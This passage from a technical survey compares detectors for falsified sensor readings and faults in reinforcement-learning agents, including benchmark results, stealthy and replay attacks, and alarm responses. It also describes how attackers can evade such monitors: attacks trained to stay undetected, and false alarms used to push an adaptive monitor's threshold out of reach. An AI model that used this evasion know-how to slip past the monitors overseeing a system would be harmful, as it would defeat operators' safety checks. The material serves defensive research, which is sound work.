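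The "shuffled readings" fault mixes up the order in time of some of the lander's readings, so each value is genuine but no longer matches the others. "Scaled motion" multiplies every change in the lander's state by a constant. "Gradual drift" introduces the same scaling gradually over 200 steps, and "engine-dependent motion" applies it only when the agent fires the main engine.

For each fault, the table lists the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC, then the fastest detector. The "window statistics" detector summarizes recent readings by their averages, spread and similar features.

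| Fault | Most accurate detector | AUROC | Delay in steps | Fastest detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
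| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 | Mahalanobis | 0.981 | 0.0 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 | Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 32.1 |
| Scaled motion | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 | Window statistics | 0.899 | 26.9 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 | Window statistics | 0.799 | 81.3 |
| Out-of-date readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 | Window statistics | 0.533 | 72.6 |
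| Engine-dependent motion | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 | CUSUM | 0.470 | 145.9 |

The first four faults trigger an alarm almost at once because they change the readings abruptly and often by a large amount. The stuck actuator takes longer to detect because it doesn't falsify any reading, and the log still contains the action the agent ordered instead of the one the engine performed. The detectors respond mainly to the lander's resulting drift into states it doesn't normally visit.

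Out-of-date readings are hard to detect because they follow one another in a normal order. Only the action doesn't match them, since the agent chose it for a more recent state. One step of engine thrust changes a lander's motion only slightly, so the mismatch is small.

For engine-dependent motion, PEDM's mean delay equals the full 334 steps, which means that it never raised a useful alarm in any of the 20 episodes. Its low AUROC partly reflects the way the test labels steps. Every step after onset counts as faulty, but the fault directly changes the motion only when the main engine fires. Suppose that happens on a share q of steps, and a detector scores those steps above every clean one but can't tell the rest apart. Its AUROC is then

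q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

With q = 0.27, this ideal detector would score 0.635, about the same as PEDM. The formula also applies to intermittent attacks. If an attacker is active on one step in ten and the researcher labels every step after onset as attacked, a detector that perfectly recognizes every strike gets an AUROC of only 0.55.

#### The most accurate detector was the slowest

Averaged over the nine faults, PEDM had the highest AUROC, 0.874, and the longest delay, 271.9 steps. Window statistics had an AUROC of 0.839 and a delay of 49.2 steps. PEDM's delay was so long because it used the maximum-score threshold described earlier, while most other detectors used a high percentile.

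PEDM was slow even on easy faults. Its shortest average delay on any of the nine faults was 115 steps. In the later study by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM used the 95th percentile as its threshold and had a mean delay of 12.5 steps. The two studies used different sets of tasks and faults, but the later study's four faults were among the original nine, so the threshold probably accounts for most of the difference.

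Neither figure is a good estimate for an operator, because the maximum-score rule rarely triggered an alarm for several faults and the percentile rule raises too many false alarms. The useful range lies between the two rules, where neither study measured PEDM's delay.

### Fifteen detectors in six tasks

The later study covers ten policies for each of six tasks: LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, the four-legged robot Ant, and a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. The main results are averages over noise, zeroed readings, sudden shifts and stuck actuators, each at five strengths.

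Their own detector is ACTI, short for Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility. It borrows an idea from physics, where comparing a process with its time-reversed version can reveal whether it is behaving normally. ACTI works in four steps:

1. A forward model predicts the change from state s to the next state s′, given s and the action a. A reverse model predicts the change back from s′ to s, given s′ and a.
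2. The detector converts each model's prediction error into a log-likelihood, using how the errors vary in clean data. It then subtracts one from the other: i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a).
3. It compares i with its clean mean and standard deviation at the same time step and takes the absolute value.
4. It averages the last 20 results to get the score.

The subtraction was meant to cancel out prediction difficulty that both models share. For example, when a robot's foot hits the ground, the motion is hard to predict in either direction, so both likelihoods fall and their difference may stay normal.

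A control called ACTI-Forward tests whether the reverse model helps. It drops that model and uses only −log q_f, with the same network design, calibration and averaging. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower than the control's, a difference that was not statistically significant, and its alarms came 2.2 steps later (95% interval 1.4 to 3.2). The control also did better on a second accuracy measure that puts more weight on precision. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward over ACTI, the detector their paper introduces.

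Calibrating per time step already appears to remove much of the shared difficulty. The forward and reverse models also learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be too alike for the reverse model to add much. Subtracting their log-likelihoods also weakens the evidence of falsified readings, because a false next state contradicts both models. Suppose the forward model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and the reverse model's error has a standard deviation of 1.25. A reading that is wrong by 5 lowers the forward log-likelihood by 12.5 and the reverse one by about 8. The difference changes by only 4.5, so subtraction cancels most of the evidence along with the shared difficulty.

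The table gives the main results. "Clean steps flagged at 95%" is the share of clean steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delays use the thresholds that were set on clean data and flagged 4% to 5% of clean steps.

| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged at 95% | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 |
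| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 28.5% | 131.8 |
| Window statistics | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |
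| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

Detectors that compare a predicted state with the received one have the four highest AUROC scores and the shortest delays. However, they are only modestly faster than random alarms, which would take about 20 steps. Even ACTI would flag about one clean step in eight if set to catch 95% of faulty steps.

ACTI's advantage was largest for weak faults. At the lowest of the five fault strengths, its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.809 for the single forward model. At the highest strengths, the gap was only 0.01 to 0.02. Since ACTI-Forward did as well as ACTI overall, the advantage probably comes from calibration and averaging, which a designer could add to almost any score.

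Computing time can add to the delay. ACTI needed about 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, and PEDM needed 222 microseconds. DEXTER needed between 4 and 117 milliseconds, depending on the task. A robot that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step, so DEXTER could fall behind on the slower tasks.

Neither study tested the distance to the nearest centroid of clean transitions. Kernel density and the Mahalanobis distance are the most similar methods in the table, but in these studies both scored single states. Their results therefore can't show how well a centroid detector that includes the action and next state would perform.

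#### Faults outside the main average

Mittag and colleagues report another 15 combinations of task and fault separately, because those faults could not be controlled well enough in all six tasks. These combinations include the hardest faults. The table shows AUROCs for some of the combinations.

| Task and fault | Mahalanobis | PEDM | DEXTER+C | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, shuffled readings | 0.788 | 0.880 | 0.862 | 0.961 |
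| Acrobot, scaled motion | 0.537 | 0.948 | 0.709 | 0.96 |
| LunarLander, scaled motion | 0.545 | 0.790 | 0.711 | 0.805 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.533 | 0.729 | 0.657 | 0.724 |
| LunarLander, out-of-date readings | 0.504 | 0.733 | 0.570 | 0.68 |
| Breakout, out-of-date readings | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.720 | 0.680 |
| Acrobot, action-dependent motion | 0.501 | 0.622 | 0.541 | 0.630 |
| Breakout, action-dependent motion | 0.419 | 0.600 | 0.480 | 0.894 |

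The Mahalanobis distance does reasonably well in the main average, but it is close to chance or worse on every type here except shuffled readings. Scaling the motion leaves most individual states looking normal, so a detector needs to examine the transitions between states.

Including the action helped ACTI much more when the readings in LunarLander were out of date. It raised AUROC from 0.517 to about 0.68 on this fault, compared with a gain of only 0.010 on the four main faults. That fits the explanation above, in which the action is the only part of the record that is out of place. In Breakout the gain was much smaller, from 0.662 to 0.680.

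### Why CUSUM did so badly

CUSUM had an average AUROC of 0.495 in *OOD-RL-Bench*, slightly worse than chance, even though it is the best possible rule under the assumptions described earlier. In the later study its AUROC was 0.740, but its mean delay was 182.5 steps, about nine times the delay that random alarms would give.

CUSUM's result in the later study is probably due mainly to the deviations it added up. It standardized each reading using a single mean and standard deviation from clean data, accumulated the deviations in both directions, and used the largest total as its score. But a lander's height falls during every normal landing, so its readings deviate from a single mean even without an attack or fault.

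Suppose the height starts two standard deviations above its mean and falls steadily to half a standard deviation above it over 40 steps. With a slack of 0.5, the excess averages 0.75 per step, so the sum reaches 30 in a normal landing. If an attack then shifts another reading by one standard deviation, the sum for that reading grows by 0.5 per step and takes 60 steps to reach 30. The study's detector also had a decay setting, which makes old deviations count for less, but ordinary movement can still make up most of the sum. Using the largest total across readings makes this worse, because the reading that drifts most determines the threshold for all the others.

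Several faults also don't produce the lasting shift in one direction that CUSUM detects. Random noise has no lasting direction, so much of it cancels out in the sum. Shuffling can even lower the sum. In clean data, a reading often stays on one side of its mean for many steps, which makes the sum grow, and shuffling breaks up these runs. This probably explains why CUSUM's AUROC for shuffled readings was below 0.5 in all five tasks with results for that fault, and as low as 0.368 in Ant.

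CUSUM can do much better with a suitable score. Kazari and colleagues used a score whose mean under clean conditions stays almost constant even as the expected action changes, and their detector caught the most damaging attacks quickly and accurately. DEXTER+C, which accumulates DEXTER's scores instead of raw readings, had an AUROC of 0.977 in HalfCheetah, close to ACTI's 0.986.

The evidence is mixed on whether accumulating anomaly scores over time shortens delay. Nasvytis and colleagues, who introduced DEXTER+C, found that accumulation significantly reduced the number of steps needed to detect anomalies. In Mittag and colleagues' study, DEXTER+C was slower than DEXTER, perhaps partly because of its stricter threshold. An earlier benchmark, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) by Mohamad Danesh and Alan Fern, applied CUSUM to a range of anomaly scores. The detectors took slightly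 longer to detect changes to the environment's motion than sensor faults, and they raised alarms on quite a large share of clean steps in both cases. The fifteen-detector study did not combine CUSUM with the per-time-step calibration recommended earlier.

### Which fault results apply to attacks

Results from clean data carry over best between faults and attacks, because they don't depend on what happens after either begins. For the same agent and environment, the share of clean steps flagged, the drift in clean scores and the computing time would be the same whether the operator is watching for a fault or an attack.

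Checking transitions probably also detects attacks better than checking single states, as it did for many faults. An attacker who alters observations can choose a state that looks normal on its own, but to pass a transition check, that state must also fit the previous state and action. Majadas and colleagues' grid example shows this advantage for a deliberate attack.

Near-immediate detection of random noise is a reasonable guide to how quickly a detector will catch a uniform attack only when the attack's perturbations are large and changing. In the fault tests, noise was independent at every step, so consecutive errors differed by about 1.4 times the typical error. Nasvytis and colleagues also tested noise in which each error is 95% of the last one plus a fresh random amount. Consecutive errors then differ by only about 0.3 times the typical error, so a transition detector has a much smaller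 change to detect. In their tests, existing detectors failed to identify such anomalies.

For the sudden shift, Mittag and colleagues moved the readings and also increased their spread, which made the changes from step to step larger. An attacker who only adds a constant leaves those changes as they were. The AUROC of 0.997 and delay of zero are therefore not good evidence that a small, steady offset would be detected.

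Out-of-date readings are the closest fault to a replay attack, in which the attacker records genuine readings and plays them back later. The poor detection results for this fault also apply to replay attacks, and a real replay could be harder to detect. The researchers edited the readings after the run, so the recorded actions did not match them. During a live replay, an agent with a fixed, non-random policy would repeat its original action for each old reading. If the attacker replayed a whole clean episode, including its rewards, the perceived transitions would be identical to clean ones, so no score calculated from them could distinguish the two.

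A stuck actuator resembles an attack on the agent's actions more than an attack on its observations. The results for this fault are still relevant to attacks that steer the agent into unfamiliar states and then stop, because the detector has to recognize the consequences. How soon those consequences appear depends on the attacker, so the delay of 32 to 45 steps in LunarLander can't be used to estimate the detection delay for such attacks.

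The average delays are the figures that transfer least well from faults to attacks. A fault's timing and direction aren't deliberate, whereas an attacker can try many false readings and keep the ones that do the most damage for the smallest rise in the score. In Pistonball, for example, Kazari and colleagues' detector was less accurate against attackers trained to evade it. A designer can use the fault results to decide which detectors to try first, but has to measure the delay on live attacks against the agent that will be deployed.

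## Limits: attacks that change little, and changes that are not attacks

An attack that leaves the distribution of the monitored data unchanged is undetectable from those data. Any alarm rule then fires equally often on attacked and clean runs, so it does no better than a random guess. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, prove that an attack has this property exactly when the KL divergence between the attacked and clean sensor data is zero for recordings of every length. Detecting such an attack requires different data, such as readings from a sensor that the attacker does not control.

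### Small differences and long delays

If the two distributions differ only slightly, a detector can still find the attack, but slowly. With a divergence of 0.01 per step and an average run length of 10,000, the delay formula given earlier gives ln(10,000)/0.01, or about 920 steps. For a normally distributed score, this divergence corresponds to a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. A 200-step mountain car episode would usually end long before the alarm.

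Even a defender who knew that any attack starts at the first step, and exactly how it shifts the score, would miss most such attacks within one episode. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate per episode would catch 37% of them in 200 steps and 80% in 500.

If the attacker returns in every episode, the defender can carry the CUSUM total over from one episode to the next. About five episodes of 200 steps would then give enough evidence. The defender has to calibrate this rule on series of clean episodes, and the attacks may harm the agent several times before the alarm.

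Attackers can train their attacks to keep the difference from normal operation small. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, tested such attacks on four simulated tasks against a detector that combines a probabilistic dynamics model with CUSUM. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the detector caught nearly all conventional attacks but very few of the trained ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also recognized conventional attacks, but they called the trained ones suspicious about as often as clean runs. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest ability to distinguish trained attacks from clean runs.

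### Does staying hidden limit the damage?

Having to avoid detection restricts an attacker's options and might also limit the harm. Bai and colleagues prove that it limits the harm in one setting, a linear system with normally distributed noise in which the attacker replaces the controller's commands. They measure damage by the error in the controller's estimate of the system's state, and by this measure an attack with zero divergence causes no damage.

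The bound gives weaker protection when the divergence is small. With one sensor, an attack with a divergence of 0.01 per step can raise the variance of the controller's prediction error by up to 21%. Reducing the divergence to 0.0001 leaves a hundredth of the evidence per step but still allows a rise of 2%, about a tenth of the original rise.

An attack that falsifies observations can be undetectable and still remove most of the agent's return. Franzmeyer and colleagues give an example with a single decision, in which the agent's expected return is 1 without an attack, 1/6 under an undetectable attack and 0 under an unrestricted one.

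The two results differ because of what the attacker controls. Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker does not falsify sensor readings, so normal readings are good evidence that the system is behaving normally. They also exclude systems in which a command can change the state without affecting any reading. When the attacker can falsify the readings, normal readings reveal much less about the true state.

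Other results fall between these extremes. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' four simulated tasks, conventional attacks did more damage than the trained ones when nobody responded to alarms. The trained attacks did more damage when the researchers counted every detected attack as harmless, which assumes a response that prevents all damage. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies attacks on an agent that manages a warehouse's stock. Two of these attacks caused similar losses, but one took about three times as long to detect.

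Russo and Proutiere also prove an upper limit on the loss when an attacker changes the agent's actions:

loss ≤ [2γR/(1 − γ)²] × TV

R is the largest possible reward. TV is the total variation distance, which here means the most that swapping one action for another can change the probability of any set of next states. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the factor in front of TV is 19,800, but no policy can have a value above 100, so the limit is informative only if TV is below about 0.005. For falsified observations, a designer has no general reason to assume that an undetected attack is mild.

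### Bellman deviation detection

A detector can also look for changes in what the readings imply about future reward. Bellman deviation detection, the Q-value check by Rani and Franceschetti mentioned earlier, does this without a model of the environment. It relies on the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The detector works in four steps:

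1. After each transition, compute the temporal-difference error, d = Q(s, a) − r − γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′.
2. Average d separately for each pair of state and action, over all visits since monitoring began.
3. Ignore pairs with too few visits for a stable average.
4. Raise an alarm if the largest average, ignoring its sign, exceeds (1 + γ)ε.

Here ε is an upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values. If the Q-values were exact, every average would tend to zero without an attack. Errors in Q(s, a) can move the average by up to ε, and errors in the next state's value by up to another γε. Without an attack, the averages therefore settle within (1 + γ)ε of zero.

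An attacker who invents transitions from an imperfect model shifts these averages. For a given state and action, the shift is the difference between the true and the invented expectation of r + γV(s′), where V is the value of the best next action. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest shift over all pairs the minimum value drift, Φ_min. Existing errors in the Q-values can cancel up to (1 + γ)ε of it, and the rest must still exceed the threshold. Reliable detection therefore requires

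Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 1.99 × 0.5 = 0.995, and Φ_min must exceed 1.99 to guarantee detection. If the drift is 3, every average under attack settles at 2.005 or more, so the alarm is certain in the long run. If the drift is 1.5, the average can settle anywhere between 0.505 and 2.495, depending on the errors in the Q-values, and the detector may miss the attack.

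Suppose the attacker's model sends the agent to the wrong next state 5% of the time, and that state is worth 40 points less than the right one. The drift is 0.99 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.98, just below the 1.99 needed for guaranteed detection. If the wrong state has the same value as the right one and brings the same reward, the drift is zero, however far apart the two states are.

Many attacks can be detected even when this condition is not met. Φ_min is a minimum over all pairs, so it falls to zero if the attacker models a single pair perfectly. But the alarm depends on the largest average, so one frequently visited pair with a big enough shift will trigger it. The condition covers the worst case, in which the agent visits only the pairs that the attacker models best.

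#### Late and intermittent attacks

Rani and Franceschetti prove that the condition stays the same if the attack starts after monitoring does, because any finite number of clean visits eventually becomes a negligible part of the average. The delay can still be long. If the drift is 3, the clean average is zero and the attack starts after 900 clean visits to a pair, the average exceeds 0.995 only after about 450 attacked visits to that pair. After 9,000 clean visits, it takes about 4,500 attacked visits. The operator can limit this delay by restarting the averages from time to time.

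If the attacker is active for only a fraction ν of the time, the shift shrinks in proportion and the condition becomes ν·Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε. The formula assumes ν is the same for every pair. An attacker who strikes only in certain states produces the full shift there and none elsewhere, so the shift at those pairs should be easier to detect than the formula implies.

#### Where the method applies

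Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a random walk with 11 positions and three actions. The agent learned from 5,000 steps and the attacker from 1,000. The largest average stayed below the threshold in a clean run and settled above it in a run under attack. In further simulations with 1,000 trials per setting, the learning time the agent needed grew in proportion to the attacker's, as the theory predicts.

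The test used a discount factor γ of only 0.4, which makes the task much easier. In their theory, the agent's required learning time grows as (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than 400,000.

The method also needs a finite set of states that the agent visits many times. The random walk has 33 state-action pairs. In mountain car, dividing position and velocity into 100 intervals each gives 30,000 pairs with the three actions. Visiting every pair 100 times would take three million steps, or 15,000 full episodes, though a trained agent would visit only some of them. If single errors have a standard deviation of 5, the average over 100 visits has a standard deviation of 0.5, about half the threshold in the example. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and neural networks to future work.

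A change in the environment, such as a worn-out motor, would also shift the same averages. They also leave open how to detect such changes from Q-values, and their detector doesn't distinguish them from attacks.

### Alarms without an attack

If attacks are rare, most alarms will have some other cause. Suppose an attacker attacks one episode in 10,000 and 1% of clean episodes trigger an alarm. Over 10,000 episodes, the operator gets about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for evidence other than the score.

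The table lists the main causes of an alarm and the evidence that points to each.

| Cause | Evidence for it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified readings | The readings disagree with a trusted second sensor, and network logs show unusual access | A faulty second sensor |
| Sensor fault | One sensor disagrees with its duplicate, even when the operator disconnects the network | An attacker inside the sensor can imitate a fault |
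| Wear | Errors grow over weeks and follow the commands to one motor, while duplicate sensors agree | A slow attack can look like wear |
| New but harmless conditions | Trusted sensors agree with the readings, and independently measured performance stays normal | Harm may appear later |
| After an attack | The readings are true again, but the agent is still in states that the clean data don't contain | The attacker may resume |

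Physical rules can help identify the aftermath of an attack. In mountain car, a false position can break the rule that links position and velocity, but true readings obey it even where the agent has never been. If the readings obey the rule again but remain far from the nearest centroid, the attacker has probably stopped and left the agent in unfamiliar territory. A learned dynamics model is less reliable here, because its predictions may also be poor in unfamiliar states. The operator should still treat the alarm as urgent, since the agent may act badly in those states.

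#### Comparing both ends of the control loop

*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates faults from attacks with two detectors. One, at the controller, checks whether the readings fit the commands. The other, beside the machine, runs a copy of the controller on the local readings and checks whether the arriving commands match the copy's output.

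A fault makes the machine behave strangely, but the controller still reacts correctly to the readings it gets. The commands therefore match the readings, and only the detector at the controller raises an alarm. A stealthy attacker makes the readings fit the commands, so that detector raises no alarm. But the commands that reach the machine don't fit its true readings, so the detector at the machine raises one. If both detectors raise alarms, Xue and colleagues' rule reports both a fault and an attack.

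In tests on a simulated drone whose motion follows linear equations, the rule correctly distinguished between a fault, a covert attack and a combination of the two. But when a fault coincided with a replay attack, the replayed readings hid the fault. Only the detector beside the drone responded, so the operator would know about the attack but not the fault.

For a reinforcement-learning agent, the equivalent check would run a copy of the frozen policy beside the sensors. In the corridor example, the copy would read cell 4 while the agent received the false reading, cell 1. If the policy gives different actions for those cells, comparing the two outputs reveals the mismatch immediately. If it gives the same action for both, the false reading does no harm at that step.

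This check needs true readings taken beside the machine, so it can't detect an attacker who deceives the sensor itself, for example by shining a light into a camera. The four-way rule also assumes that attacks are stealthy, so it would report a crude attack that sets off both detectors as an attack plus a fault, even though the machine was sound.

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) uses the opposite arrangement. It puts fault detection beside the machine, where attacks do not affect the result, and attack detection at the control station. The machine reports any fault to the station, so a station alarm without a fault report can be treated as an attack. An attacker who blocks these reports could therefore make a fault look like an attack.

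#### Logs and deliberate tests

Computer logs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the readings. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines logs with physical measurements from small-scale energy systems, using patterns based on expert knowledge to connect logged events with their physical effects. Its five case studies include false data, ordinary faults, attacks that corrupt a computer's memory, and a false classification. The process is only partly automatic, so it suits an investigation after an alarm better than a decision within a few steps.

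The operator can also test the readings actively. Rani and Franceschetti describe a known defence against replay attacks, in which the controller adds a small secret signal, or watermark, to its commands. Old recordings do not respond to the watermark, so they differ from true readings even where a passive detector might have had no difference to find. The watermark makes control slightly worse, and an attacker who can simulate the system's response to each command could still pass a simple version of the test.

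### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response is to halt. This works for a robot arm that can stop safely, but a drone in flight or a car on a motorway needs a controlled way to stop. Halting also lets an attacker easily disrupt the service, because any falsification that triggers the alarm stops the agent.

A fallback controller keeps the system running after an alarm. Suppose it achieves 70% of the agent's normal return and 1% of clean episodes trigger a false alarm. Even if it takes over for the whole of those episodes, the false alarms reduce the average return by only 0.3%. Halting at the start of those episodes would reduce it by 1%, if a halted episode has zero return. However, the fallback must not depend on the falsified sensor, and it must handle whatever state the attack has produced.

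For some linear systems, a fallback need not perform worse. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) rewrites a controller so that it behaves the same without an attack but relies less on a compromised sensor. In a simulation with falsified readings from a sensor essential to the original controller, the new version reduced the attack's effect on one of the two control signals but slightly increased it on the other. A second reinforcement-learning policy, trained without the suspect sensor, would not be guaranteed to perform as well as the first.

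#### Replacing the observation

The agent can also keep acting, using a corrected observation. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* uses one neural network to flag suspicious observations and another to estimate the true ones. The detector learns from clean data alone, but the denoiser also needs attacked examples, which the researchers made by simulating two types of attack on recorded clean observations.

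The tests of the defence covered ten agents, two for each of five simulated robots, and four types of attack. Without an attack, the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their normal reward. Under attack, the benefit varied. One agent controlling a humanoid earned 431 points without the defence and 4,849 with it, close to the 5,438 it earned when not attacked. For an agent controlling a four-legged robot, the defence raised the score from −157 to only 1,042, compared with 5,538 when not attacked.

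The researchers also tested attackers who knew about both networks. In the worst case, a defended agent's reward fell by another 28%, but in some cases it rose, once by 63%. An attacker with more information should never have to do worse, so these attacks were probably not the strongest possible, and stronger ones could reduce the reward by more than 28%.

These results are better than those of the LunarLander defence described earlier, which reused old observations and made matters worse. Visual foresight's predicted frames also failed to protect the agent from some attacks. Long attacks are difficult for any such method because each estimate must rely on older true observations or earlier estimates.

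Replacing suspect observations is most dangerous when the detector mistakes a real change in the environment for an attack. If an unfamiliar obstacle appears, a denoiser trained on clean data may remove it from the observation, and the agent will drive into it. Halting would waste time but avoid the collision. Replacement therefore makes most sense when other evidence suggests that the readings are falsified, and for the few steps before a fallback takes over.

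### Monitors that keep learning

If harmless changes cause many alarms, the operator may want the detector to learn from them. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, do this for robots controlled by models that take images and instructions as input. Their monitor, SFF, predicts whether an episode will fail. After each episode, it receives the outcome and refits only the last layer of its network. A penalty keeps that layer close to its original version while few outcomes are available.

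SFF adjusts its alarm threshold only after successful episodes, because an alarm can be false only in those. The threshold τ changes by

0.05 × (alarm − 0.1)

where "alarm" is 1 if the episode raised one and 0 if not. A false alarm raises τ by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when 10% of successful episodes raise an alarm, which is the target rate.

Updating the monitor helped when conditions changed. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robots, with unannounced switches to a new task or a new version of the policy. After the switches, SFF separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.536 for the same monitor without updates. Both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 SFF had reached 0.71, while the monitor without updates was at 0.51. In simulations with changes in lighting, objects,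 cameras and wear, SFF did better on four of five test suites, by 0.021 to 0.050.

Learning also lowered scores when nothing changed. On the real robots' first task, before any switch, SFF scored 0.56 and the frozen monitor scored 0.62. A monitor that retrained from scratch whenever it detected a change did worse than the frozen one on all six simulated suites, including the one the researchers had used to design SFF.

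#### Missing and wrong outcomes

SFF requires the outcome of each episode, but if an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the episode would have succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues simulated stopping the robot at half of all alarms and found little effect on how well SFF ranked the episodes.

Stopping at every alarm could be much worse for the threshold τ. No episode with an alarm would then count as a success, so τ would never rise. Each success without an alarm would lower it by another 0.005, until nearly every episode raised an alarm. An operator who wants to use such a rule has to let some flagged episodes continue under supervision, or freeze the threshold.

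In the simulations, wrong outcomes did more harm than missing ones. Reversing 20% of the outcomes lowered the AUROC on all five test suites, by 0.006 to 0.038. On the real runs, which had far fewer outcomes, losing half of them was worse and lowered the AUROC by 0.060.

#### Learning the attack as normal

Jadhav and colleagues tested changing conditions and failures, but no attacks. An attacker could gradually shift what such a monitor treats as normal, as with the updated thresholds discussed earlier. Suppose a centroid detector moves the nearest centroid 1% of the way towards each new transition. If an attack shifts every transition by the same amount, the centroid covers half the distance in 69 steps and 90% in about 230. The score then falls almost to its usual level while the attack continues.

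Relying on outcomes gives SFF some protection, provided that they come from a person or sensor the attacker cannot influence. But an attacker could use false readings to trigger alarms in episodes that still succeed, and each such episode would raise the threshold by 0.045. Seven in a row would raise it from 0.70 to above 1, the highest possible score, and no alarm could occur until the threshold came back down.

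The safest arrangement is to keep the original detector running unchanged alongside the one that learns. If only the original raises an alarm, the learning detector may have adapted to a harmless change or to an attack. The operator can use a trusted sensor to find out which before accepting the new data as clean. A fixed upper limit on the threshold and a delay before new data enter the training set also help, because they give the operator time to discover an attack before the detector adapts to it.
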